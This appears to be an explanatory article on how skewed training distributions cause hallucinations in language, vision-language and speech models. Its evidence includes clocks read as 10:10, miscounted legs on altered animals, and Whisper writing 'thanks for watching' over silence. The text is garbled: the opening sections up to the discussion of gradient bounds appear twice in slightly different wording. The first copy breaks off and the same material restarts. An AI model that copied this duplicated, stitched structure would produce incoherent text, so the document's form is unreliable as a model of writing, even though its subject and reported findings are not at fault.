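# Training-distribution artefacts as a cause of hallucination in language and multimodal models

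## How the make-up of a training set can produce false statements

A language model continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). A hallucination is an output presented as true that is false or unsupported by the model's input. Some hallucinations repeat errors in the training data. Others arise even when all of that data is true, because some facts appear too rarely, some answers are far more common than the alternatives, and some things nearly always appear together.

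In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Researchers in machine translation first used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the source sentence. In work on summarisation it came to cover any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one, and later it spread to factual error in general. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and proposes that anyone who counts hallucinations should first state a reference world, meaning whatever settles what is true for the task, and a rule for conflicts between sources. If a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional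 and has no address, the reply is a hallucination when measured against the passage but correct when measured against the real world. For a question about a photograph, the reference is usually the photograph, so calling a banana yellow is a hallucination if the one in the picture is blue.

The training distribution is how often each item, and each combination of items, occurs in the data from which a model learns. A training-distribution artefact is a pattern in that data that the model has learned but that does not hold where people use the model. A well-known source of such artefacts is photographs of clocks, which mostly show ten past ten. A default answer is the most common answer in training for a given kind of input, which the model gives even though the input shows otherwise. A counterfactual input is one that someone has altered or chosen so that the default answer is wrong, such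 as a blue banana.

### True data, false answers

An artefact differs from plain misinformation. The survey *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) lists both, noting that a model may reproduce falsehoods from web text and may also learn misleading associations, such as a company's name with an outdated stock ticker. An engineer can delete a false page, but there may be none to delete if the fault lies in the proportions of the training data.

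Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, isolated this problem in a synthetic dataset. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes (date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city), and wrote their biographies from templates. With an adjustable probability ρ, a person got the attribute linked to their surname, much as surnames ending in "-kov" often go with a Russian birthplace; otherwise the attribute was drawn at random. Every biography was accurate, but as ρ rose, models trained on these texts gave more confident false answers that matched the surname's linked attribute. Models that had learned to reply "I don't know" about people not in their training data did so less often, and accuracy on people whose biographies they had seen also fell. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

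When ρ is 0.9, a guess from the surname is right about nine times in ten for a new person from the same population, so the regularity is worth learning. The problem arises when the model states the guess as a fact about someone who is an exception or who belongs to a population without the pattern.

Kalai and colleagues reach a compatible result by proof. They show that fitting a model to the distribution of text leads to certain kinds of error even when the training data are error-free. A model could trivially avoid false statements by always answering "I don't know" or by only reciting its (true) training documents. But either model would fit the distribution of language badly, and fitting it is the goal of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The proof covers errors in general, not specifically those caused by artefacts.

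### What next-token training rewards

In pretraining, the model predicts each token after the first in a document from the tokens before it, so a document of *t* tokens provides *t* − 1 predictions. For each prediction, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This loss is close to zero if that probability was near 1 and large if it was near 0. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss.

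Suppose a skewed training set contains a certain kind of question with two possible answers, and the default answer is right nine times out of ten. A model that gives both answers equal probability has an average loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). A model that gives the default 90% has a loss of 0.33. Raising the default to 99% increases the loss to 0.47, because the loss on each rare exception becomes very large. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

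The training loss does not depend on why a cue accompanies an answer, so a model learns any cue that helps it predict, whether the link comes from a law of nature, a habit of photographers or a coincidence of sampling. Even a model whose probabilities match the data perfectly can still make systematic errors. Many applications have the model always output its most probable answer. If that answer is correct in 90% of cases with a given cue, the model gives it in all of them and is wrong in the remaining 10%.

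A model could avoid these errors by using the rest of the input to recognise the exceptions, or by memorising each one. But it cannot memorise everything. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, point out that the number of parameters needed for near-zero loss on a dataset without duplicates grows in proportion to the number of examples, whereas the open model OLMo-7B has about 7 billion parameters and a training set of roughly 3 trillion tokens. Models therefore rely on partial cues. In one of the paper's examples, the text describes a successful singer, born in New York, whose name begins with "El". The model continues with Elton John, who was not born there, instead of Elvis Crespo, who would have fitted the description.

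### Why rare exceptions get a weak signal

Sun and colleagues also derive a bound on how strongly training can teach any one association. Take a phrase *s*, meaning some tokens in a fixed order, possibly with others in between, and a token *y* that may follow. In simplified notation:

signal(*s*, *y*) ≤ *C* × *P*(*s*) × | *q*(*y* | *s*) − *p*(*y* | *s*) |

Here *P*(*s*) is the share of training sequences that contain the phrase. The last factor is the gap between *q*, the average probability the model gives to *y* in those sequences, and *p*, the share of them in which *y* follows. *C* combines constants and the size of the model's attention weights. The signal is the pair's contribution to the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each adjustment to the parameters.

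The training signal from a phrase is at most the phrase's frequency multiplied by the error in the model's prediction. If a phrase occurs in one sequence in a thousand and the prediction is off by 0.1, the product is 0.0001. If another phrase occurs in one sequence in a million and the prediction is off by 0.9, the product is 0.0000009, less than a hundredth of the first. Training can therefore keep improving a common association that is already nearly right while barely correcting a rare one that is almost completely wrong.

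The derivation assumes a simplified form of attention (the mechanism that combines information from different positions in a text) and sequences of equal length that end in the same token. It also gives only an upper bound on the signal, so a frequent phrase may still get a weak one. The more serious problem, and I think the easiest to forget, is that the derivation describes a gradient rather than a change in the model.

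## How the make-up of a training set can produce false statements

A language model continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). A hallucination is an output that the model presents as true but that is false or unsupported by its input. Some hallucinations repeat errors in the training data. Others arise even though every item in the data is true, because some facts appear too rarely, some answers are far more common than their alternatives, and some things nearly always appear together.

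In a simple example of hallucination from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Researchers in machine translation first used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the source sentence. In work on summarisation it came to cover any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one, and later it spread to factual error in general. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace this history in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. They propose that anyone who counts hallucinations should first state a reference world, meaning whatever determines what is true for the task, and a rule for conflicts between sources. For example, if a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and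 a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no address, the reply is a hallucination relative to the passage but correct about the real world. For a question about a photograph, the reference is usually the photograph, so if the banana in the picture is blue, the answer "yellow" is a hallucination.

The training distribution is how often each item, and each combination of items, occurs in a model's training data. A training-distribution artefact is a pattern in that data that the model has learned as a general rule but that does not hold where people use the model. A well-known example comes from photographs of clocks, most of which show ten past ten. The default answer is the most common answer in training for a given kind of input, and the model gives it even when the input shows otherwise. A counterfactual input, such as a picture of a blue banana, is one that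 someone has altered or chosen so that the default answer is wrong.

### True data, false answers

An artefact differs from plain misinformation. The survey *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may reproduce falsehoods from web text and may also learn misleading associations, such as a company's name with an outdated stock ticker. An engineer can delete a false page, but if the fault lies in the proportions of the training data, there may be no false page to delete.

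Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, built a dataset free of factual errors to isolate this effect. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes (date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city), and wrote their biographies from templates. Each surname was linked to particular attributes, much as surnames ending in "-kov" often go with a Russian birthplace. A person received the attribute linked to their surname with probability ρ, and a randomly drawn one otherwise. As ρ rose, models trained on the biographies gave confident false answers that matched the surname. Models that had learned to reply "I don't know" about people absent from the training data did so less often, and accuracy on people in the training data also fell. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

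At a ρ of 0.9, guessing from the surname gives the right answer for about nine in ten new people from the same population, which is why learning the regularity lowers the model's training error. The guess becomes a problem when the model states it as fact about one of the exceptions, or about someone from a population without the pattern.

In a compatible result, Kalai and colleagues prove that fitting a model to the distribution of text leads to certain kinds of error even when the training data are error-free. A model could avoid false statements by always answering "I don't know" or by only reciting its (true) training documents. But either model would fit the distribution of language badly, and fitting it is the goal of pretraining, the first stage of training. The proof concerns errors in general, not artefacts specifically.

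### What next-token training rewards

In pretraining, the model makes *t* − 1 predictions on a document of *t* tokens, each of the next token given the ones before it. For each prediction, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This loss is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and large when it is near 0. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss.

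Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a certain kind of question has two possible answers and the default answer appears in 90% of the training examples. A model that gives each answer a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69 (in natural logarithms). Giving the default 90% lowers the loss to 0.33, but giving it 99% raises the loss to 0.47, because the loss on the rare exceptions becomes very large. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

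A correlation between a cue and an answer can lower the loss equally whether it comes from a law of nature, a habit of photographers or a coincidence of sampling, so the model learns whichever helps. Even a model whose probabilities match the data perfectly can be systematically wrong. If an answer accompanies a cue 90% of the time in the data, a model that always outputs its most probable answer will give that answer every time the cue appears and will be wrong about every exception.

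A model could avoid these errors by using the rest of the input to recognise the exceptions, or by memorising them one by one. But it cannot memorise everything. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* that near-zero loss on a dataset without duplicates requires the number of parameters to grow in proportion to the number of examples. The open model OLMo-7B has about 7 billion parameters and a training set of roughly 3 trillion tokens. Models therefore rely on partial cues. In one example, the text describes a successful singer, born in New York, whose name begins with "El". The model completes the name as Elton John, who was not born there, instead of Elvis Crespo, who fits the description.

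### Why rare exceptions get a weak signal

Sun and colleagues also derive a bound on how strongly training can teach any one association. Take a phrase *s*, meaning some tokens in a fixed order, possibly with others in between, and a token *y* that may follow. In simplified notation:

signal(*s*, *y*) ≤ *C* × *P*(*s*) × | *q*(*y* | *s*) − *p*(*y* | *s*) |

Here *P*(*s*) is the share of training sequences that contain the phrase. The last factor is the gap between *q* and *p*, where *q* is the average probability the model gives to *y* in those sequences and *p* is the share of them in which *y* actually follows. *C* combines constants with the size of the model's attention weights. The signal is the pair's contribution to the gradient, which training uses to compute each adjustment to the parameters.

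The training signal from a phrase can be no larger than the phrase's frequency multiplied by the error in the model's prediction. If a phrase occurs in one sequence in a thousand and the prediction is off by 0.1, the product is 0.0001. If another phrase occurs in one sequence in a million and the prediction is off by 0.9, the product is 0.0000009, less than a hundredth as large. Training can therefore keep refining a common association that is already nearly right while barely correcting a rare one that the model gets almost completely wrong.

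The derivation assumes a simplified form of attention (the mechanism by which a model combines information from different positions in a text) and sequences of equal length that end in the same token. It also gives only an upper limit on the strength of the training signal, so a frequent phrase may still get a weak one. A more serious limitation is that the derivation covers only gradients, which an optimiser then turns into parameter updates, and optimisers differ greatly in how they treat rare items.

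Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, use a toy problem to show why gradient descent learns rare classes slowly. At each step, the remaining error on a class is multiplied by 1 − απ, where α is the step size and π is the frequency of the class, so a class that is a thousand times rarer needs roughly a thousand times as many steps. Adam, long the usual optimiser for language models, behaves more as if it used only the sign of the gradient, in which case the speed of learning does not depend on class frequency.

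In practice, how well a model learns rare facts depends partly on the optimiser. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a small model on questions about invented people. The most common people had 196,608 training examples each, and the rarest had six. After 10,000 steps, accuracy on the rarest group was 12.6% with gradient descent, 26.4% with Adam and 97.6% with Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the strength of an update across its independent directions. With Adam, accuracy was 89.0% for people with 24 examples each. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) reports a result in the same direction for rare words in a corpus of short stories.

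A model may therefore have learned a fact badly if the fact has a low count, but how badly also depends on the optimiser and the length of training. The choice of optimiser does not change where the loss is lowest, so if a model cannot tell the exceptions from the rule, the best fit to the data in the illustration is still 9 to 1.

### Skewed data and weak perception together

In the same illustration, where training favours the default 9 to 1, the input may carry evidence for the true answer. Suppose a slightly unclear photograph favours the true answer 4 to 1, so that a model with no prior leaning would give it a probability of 80%. Combining the two means dividing 9 by 4, which leaves odds of 2.25 to 1 for the default, so the default wins with a probability of about 69%. If a sharper photograph favours the true answer 20 to 1, the combined odds are 20 to 9 in its favour, and the true answer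 wins with a probability of about 69%.

The error here requires both the skewed training data and the blurred photograph. The model would be right if either the data were balanced or the photograph were sharp, so there is no single cause, though an engineer can still ask which problem is easier to fix.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested four vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. They paired each of 2,765 questions with an image and a passage that supported different answers, then blurred the image or replaced words in the passage. Blurring moved the answers towards the text, and on scanned documents a mild blur was enough to flip one model's preference. Adding a model's prior leaning to the evidence from the text and the evidence from the image, all expressed as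 log odds, predicted its preferences well, explaining 80 to 86% of the variance for three models and 69% for the fourth.

The fit needed a separate weight for each kind of evidence, so the clean division above is only an approximation. Barua and colleagues measured the prior leaning by asking the question without an image or passage, and did not trace it to training data. Their result supports the arithmetic but does not show where the 9 to 1 ratio comes from.

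### The parts of a vision-language model

A vision-language model typically has four parts, and a fault in any of them can produce the same false statement. The vision encoder turns an image into numerical features. A connector converts those features into a form the language model can process alongside text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the general approach as bringing features from different media into one shared space. The language model combines the converted features with the words of the question. Its last layer, the output head, turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. The model may answer wrongly because the encoder never captured a detail, or because a strong expectation from language overrode a detail the encoder did capture. Liu and colleagues note that benchmark designers already separate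 these two failures.

### From association to cause

Two things are associated if they vary together. Here, one causes the other if changing it while holding everything else fixed would change the other. Sun and colleagues found an association between OLMo-7B's false answers and its open training data. They used a tracing algorithm to find phrases that triggered particular false answers, then measured what share of the training documents containing each phrase also contained the false answer. These shares correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the phrase triggered the false answer. That correlation is strong, but a third factor, such as the popularity of a topic, could in principle raise both.

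The surname study contains both kinds of evidence. The researchers could not set ρ for commercial models such as GPT-5, so they used co-occurrence in Wikipedia articles as a stand-in and found that confidence rose with it, which shows only an association. In their own models they set ρ and kept the rest of the training setup fixed, so the change in behaviour must come from ρ.

An investigation of a suspected artefact runs from cheap tests to expensive ones, and from association towards cause.

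| Step | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Try counterfactual inputs | The errors repeat one default answer | Whether the data or some other fault produces it |
| Count rare facts, common rivals and co-occurring objects in the data | Errors go with particular frequencies | Whether a third factor drives both |
| Examine the vision encoder and the architecture | Whether a rival explanation accounts for the errors | Which data, if any, taught the default |
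| Trace a false answer to phrases and documents | Likely sources | Whether the answer would change without them |
| Change the data and train again | The skew causes errors in that model | Whether other models respond alike |
| Correct the skew | The error rate falls | What else changed |

Outsiders can rarely complete every step, because the later ones require the training data, the model's internals or the means to retrain it, and for most commercial models only the developer has these.

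## Show that the errors repeat a default answer

The first step is to check whether the model repeats the same error, which only requires asking it questions. A single wrong answer is weak evidence of a training-distribution artefact. A model that cannot locate the hands of a clock will misread the clock whatever its training data looked like, but its wrong answers should vary. If the model is falling back on a default answer, it should repeat the same wrong answer.

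### How to set up the test

The investigator writes down the suspected default before collecting any answers, because it is easy to find some pattern in the errors afterwards. The investigator then prepares counterfactual inputs, for which the default is wrong, and pairs each with an ordinary input that is as similar as possible in every other respect. For example, a picture of a dog with five legs is paired with a picture of the same dog with four. The ordinary picture tests whether the model recognises the animal and can handle the question, but not whether it counts, because a model that recalls "four" without counting also answers correctly.

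People should answer the same questions as the model. If they fail too, the picture may be ambiguous or the alteration too small to notice, and the model's failure needs no separate explanation.

Accuracy treats all wrong answers alike, so it can't show whether errors repeat a default. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, also measure a "bias rate", the share of all answers that match a default fixed in advance. Dividing the bias rate by the error rate gives the share of errors that match the default. In one of their tasks, models were correct 22.44% of the time and gave the default 43.45% of the time, so the default made up 56% of the errors (43.45 / 77.56).

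How strongly 56% points to a default depends on what errors a model without one would make. If a picture shows a dog with one extra leg, a model that has no default but sometimes miscounts by one, equally often in either direction, will answer "four" in half of its errors. Poor counting would then look like a default. Adding two or three legs instead removes much of the ambiguity, as does testing the model on an unfamiliar object that has the same number of parts but no usual count.

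The suspicion that the model repeats a default answer is refuted if its wrong answers vary and the default is no more common among them than ordinary misreading would make it. A high error rate on ordinary inputs would also count against the suspicion, because the default is correct for those inputs and a model that relied on it would do well.

### Clocks at ten past ten

Clocks suit this test because the time on a dial is a matter of fact and the default answer, "10:10", is well known. A dial can show 720 different times to the minute (12 × 60), so if a model's errors were spread evenly, about 0.14% of them would be "10:10".

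Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, introduced MeasureBench, a set of 2,442 questions about clocks, gauges, rulers and other instruments. They excluded photographs of clocks showing 10:10 and chose the times on computer-generated clocks at random, so almost every answer of "10:10" is an error. The table gives the percentage of all answers that were "10:10" for seven of the models.

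| Model | Synthetic clocks | Real clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.74% | 72.88% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 7.78% | 29.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.30% | 26.27% |
| GPT-5 | 6.30% | 20.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.33% | 11.86% |
| Grok 4 | 4.81% | 3.39% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.85% | 0.00% |

The percentages imply a set of 118 real clocks. If errors were spread evenly across all times, we would expect the answer "10:10" for fewer than one of them. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, gave that answer for 86, and GPT-5 gave it for 24.

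Llama 4 Scout never answered 10:10 for a real clock, so the suspected default does not appear in this model's answers for these photographs. Scout still read instruments poorly, with 8.2% accuracy on real dials of all kinds. Its result is a useful control because it shows that a model can read dials badly without defaulting to 10:10.

An even spread over 720 times is a lenient baseline, because real misreadings have patterns, such as confusing the hour hand with the minute hand. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, found that GPT-4.1 read standard synthetic clocks with an average error of about four minutes. When they made the hands thinner and added arrowheads, the average error rose to about an hour. The model had mixed up the hands on 45 of the 144 altered clocks that they could classify. Its average error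 was 2.8 hours on those 45 and 15 minutes on the rest.

Confusing the hour and minute hands can explain many wrong times, but not why 86 of 118 answers were 10:10. Swapping the hands gives a reading of roughly 10:10 only when the clock shows about 1:51, and a varied set of clocks contains far too few of those.

Neither more reasoning before the answer nor a larger language model reliably helped. Turning on reasoning mode lowered the share of real clocks that Claude Opus 4.1 read as "10:10" from 13.56% to 12.71%, but raised it from 3.39% to 12.71% for the open model InternVL3.5-8B. The versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, whose vision encoders are the same size, gave "10:10" for 23.73%, 21.19% and 72.88% of the clocks, respectively.

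Lin and colleagues also found that models' readings of other instruments peaked at multiples of ten, although the true readings were spread smoothly. This is weaker evidence of a default than reading 10:10 on a clock that shows half past four. A model that locates a needle only roughly might reasonably round 19 to 20, as a person would, but rounding cannot explain the clock error.

Newer models read clocks better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the top model scored 50.1% on ClockBench, a test of analog clock reading. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* lists a human baseline of 90.7%. The model's accuracy score does not show whether its wrong answers cluster at 10:10 or scatter.

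### The same default in image generators

Models that draw clocks show the same default as models that read them. For *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image generators in October 2026 for pictures of three identical clocks. When the prompt didn't mention a time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. Because these images don't contradict the prompt, the figure measures how strong the default is, not how often the models hallucinate.

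The counterfactual prompt asked for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Across the 20 generators that Cazzaniga classed as current, the share of images with all three clocks at 10:10 fell from 69% to 21%, but only 34% of images had all three times right. Describing the position of each hand in words worked no better than giving the time in digits. With a simple drawing of the three dials attached, the 18 generators that accept such a drawing got all three times right in 75% of images and set all three clocks to 10:10 in 2%.

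Individual models varied widely around these averages. GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time from text alone. Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 set every dial to 10:10, whether the prompt gave no time, a time in digits or a description of the hands. In a pilot run, six images had the requested time printed on the dial, for instance in the date window, while the hands stayed at 10:10. The prompt evidently affected these images, but not the position of the hands, which has a strong default.

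Two AI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, read the dials in the main study. If these readers had a 10:10 default of their own, they would inflate the number that the study set out to measure. Cazzaniga had them report where each hand pointed instead of the time, and hid the requested times from them. More reassuringly, they found the correct, varied times in most of the images made with a drawing attached, which they could not have done if they usually answered 10:10. They agreed on 96.0% of dials, but errors that both readers share would go unnoticed, and no person has yet checked a sample of the dials on which they agreed.

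Older open generators do worse. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) tested Flux.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Fewer than one clock in a hundred had both hands within 6 degrees (one minute's movement of the minute hand) of the requested position. The generators often defaulted to common poses such as 10:10.

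### Familiar things with the wrong number of parts

The default time comes from a habit of photographers. Other defaults, such as a chicken having two legs, are almost always true in the real world. They cause hallucinations when the model reports the usual number instead of the one in the picture.

Vo and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things, typically by adding or removing a single part. They gave birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, put a fourth stripe on the Adidas logo, and changed flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini neutral questions about the pictures, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

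All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers matched the default. Accuracy on the animal pictures was among the lowest, at 2.12%. Repeating each experiment five times changed the average by less than one percentage point, so the errors were not due to chance in any one run.

When a test changes a count by one, simple miscounting would also often produce the default answer. But it would produce about as many errors in the opposite direction. Here the default made up three quarters of all answers, and all other wrong answers together made up roughly a tenth.

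In the human baseline, people under time pressure scored between about 45% and 96%. That is much better than the models, but the lower scores suggest that some of the pictures were hard to judge quickly.

Vo and colleagues then removed the backgrounds, for example by cutting an animal out of its surroundings. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of default answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. The familiar setting evidently helps to trigger the default. Default answers fell by about 41 points while correct answers rose by only 21, so roughly half of the answers that moved away from the default became other mistakes. We would expect this if the models were also weak at counting and the default answers had masked it. For flags and boards, the researchers had to redraw the picture with code, which changed more than the background.

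In the models that reason before answering, accuracy on part of the questions rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer and then fell, while the share of default answers kept falling. This is a correlation across questions, and the longer reasoning may not have caused the drop in accuracy, because harder pictures may lead to longer reasoning. When o4-mini could use tools to crop and enlarge the picture, it did so for only 29.66% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by 1.9 points.

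### Matched pairs of pictures

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built a stricter version of the test. An image generator made an ordinary picture of a familiar subject, then changed the number of one feature while keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background. The researchers checked every picture by hand and kept 554 pairs of original and edited pictures, covering 379 subjects. Most counts are small, to limit errors caused by models counting worse as numbers rise. Many edits change the count by more than one, such as a cat with three tails.

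| | Ordinary pictures | Counterfactual pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The human scores show that the altered pictures are hardly more difficult to see. These scores somewhat overstate how well one person would do, because they use the majority answer of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes, while each model answered alone. On the other hand, people saw each picture for only a few seconds. Neither difference is nearly enough to explain a gap of 48 percentage points.

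On the counterfactual pictures, 39.1% of the models' answers were the usual count and 11.4% were some other wrong number, so the usual count made up 77% of the errors. Each question offered four options, so a model that guessed evenly among the three wrong ones would pick the usual count in a third of its errors. When models had to supply the number themselves, accuracy was similar, at 46.8%, and 39.3% of the answers were still the usual count, so models default to it even when it isn't listed as an option.

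Models gave the default answer, the usual count, more often when a picture had a part missing, such as a three-legged animal (64 to 67% of pictures), than when it had an extra part (22 to 36%). A missing leg leaves nothing to see, so the picture contains less evidence against the default. This matches the previous section's account, in which models follow their prior leaning when the evidence in the input is weak.

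Several small experiments suggest that recognising the subject triggers the default answer. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, average accuracy on the counterfactual pictures rose by 4.3 points. Warning the models that some pictures had been altered produced the same gain. Turning on reasoning in four of the models added 3.8 points. These gains are small, and most of the default answers remained.

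The 16 models include two commercial ones from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both tested with reasoning off. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary pictures, but on counterfactual ones it scored lower than the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). Neither commercial model was its maker's strongest by autumn 2026, so the results do not establish how often the strongest models at that time fall back on the usual count.

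Model size has no consistent effect across these studies. In most of the open families in CounterCount, larger models gave fewer default answers, but Vo and colleagues found that the larger Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL models gave more of them than the smaller ones.

### Words written over silence

Hallucinations are unusually easy to identify in speech recognition when a recording contains no speech, because the correct transcript is empty. Any words the model outputs are hallucinated, so no judge has to compare meanings.

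In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran large-v3, a version of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, on 301,317 recordings of everyday sounds, noise and silence. They had removed everything labelled as speech, singing or music. Whisper produced text for 40.3% of the files. The table shows how often some phrases occurred among these hallucinated transcripts.

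| Text | Share of hallucinated transcripts |
|---|---|
| thank you | 24.76% |
| thanks for watching | 10.32% |
| so | 3.80% |
| thank you for watching | 2.58% |
| meow | 0.48% |
| subtitles by the amara org community | 0.46% |
| subtitles by steamteamextra | 0.03% |
| hello everyone welcome to my channel | 0.02% |

Two phrases make up about 35% of the hallucinated transcripts, and the ten most common make up more than half. The rarer phrases are better evidence of where the errors come from. "Thank you" could have come from almost any collection of speech, but a credit to the volunteers of Amara, a subtitling website, belongs in a subtitle file and is rarely spoken. Barański and colleagues take such phrases as a sign that OpenAI trained Whisper on video transcripts. The errors probably arise because subtitle files carry credits and farewells at moments when nobody is speaking, so training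 pairs those words with silence or background noise.

The default does not explain everything on the list. A third of the hallucinated transcripts contained text that occurred only once in the experiment. Some of the repeated ones are hardly hallucinations, since "meow" may be a fair description of a recording of a cat.

The researchers also cut and joined 200 of the recordings to make versions of different lengths. Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the thirty-second versions. The same sound often produced different words at different lengths, so the words did not depend on the sound alone. At both one and thirty seconds, about 84% of the hallucinated transcripts came from the 30 most common texts, compared with 47% at ten seconds.

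In a further experiment, they added either silence or other sounds to recordings of real speech. They detected hallucinations by looking for looped text and phrases from a stock list. Hallucination rates were similar, at 17.1% with silence and 21.1% with other sounds. But stock phrases appeared in 67.5% of the hallucinations with silence and only 21.6% of those with other sounds, where most of the errors were loops. More of the output seems to come from the default when there is less to hear.

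Whisper's overall hallucination rate varies greatly with the test recordings, so a single percentage should not be used to describe the model in general. Before applying their repair, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala measured 44.25% for large-v3 on one collection of environmental sounds and 76.08% on a collection of city sounds (*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, 2026). Aparin, Popov and colleagues found 86.88% on a third set, and 72.63% for the much smaller Whisper small on the same set (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026).

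Newer speech recognisers also output text when given noise. In a comparison with its own system, *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 25.2% for both Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR and 29.3% for Funasr-ASR on its own set of noise recordings. These rates show that the models hallucinate, but showing that they repeat a default answer would require a list of their outputs. Whisper's phrases could also spread to models trained on its transcripts, which include Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026).

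### Harm to the people in the recordings

Hallucinations are much rarer on ordinary speech but can do more damage. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short interview recordings through Whisper in spring 2023. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said.

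Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of these hallucinations harmful. Some added violence, such as a knife and several killings after a remark about a boy and an umbrella. Others invented names, family relationships or illnesses, which could do damage in a medical record. A third group made the speaker sound like a broadcaster. One transcript added "Thank you for watching!" after a speaker trailed off in a sentence about Cinderella dancing with the prince.

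Hallucinations were more common in recordings with a larger share of time without speech. People with aphasia tend to pause for longer, so their transcripts were more likely to include words they never said. This agrees with the experiments on silence, although pauses in an interview differ from a recording with no speaker.

The study is better evidence of harm than of a default answer. To find hallucinations, the researchers transcribed each recording twice and looked for transcripts that differed between the runs and were longer than what the person had said. This filter would have missed a stock phrase that appeared identically both times, so the results cannot show what share of Whisper's errors on real speech comes from a few defaults.

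### A cause inferred from the answers

None of these studies counted examples in the training data. Lin and colleagues reason from advertisers' known habits, and report that the share of "10:10" answers fell when they trained one model further on evenly distributed times. Fu and colleagues show web search results in which most clocks show times near 10:10, but search results are not a training set. Cazzaniga calls an origin in the training data plausible but says the study does not test it.

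The inference is strongest when a model could hardly have made the error any other way, as when it transcribes traffic noise as a subtitle credit. A wrong leg count is weaker evidence, because a model could have learned to expect four legs from captions, photographs or encyclopedia articles, and its answer would be "four" in each case.

The evidence is mixed on whether the default answer comes from text or from the picture. Vo and colleagues found that adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas" on a logo with four stripes, lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, and they take this as a sign that the default comes from text. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", saw almost no change, and concluded that the picture triggers the default. Both could be right, since a picture may trigger an expectation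 that the model learned from text.

An error can look like a default even when the training data has no skew for that subject. In one task, Vo and colleagues invented grids in which the number of marks per cell follows a regular pattern, then broke the pattern in one cell. No such grid existed on the internet, yet 56% of the errors matched the number that the surrounding cells suggested. The expected answer came from the rest of the picture, but a researcher who saw only the wrong answers could have mistaken it for something memorised.

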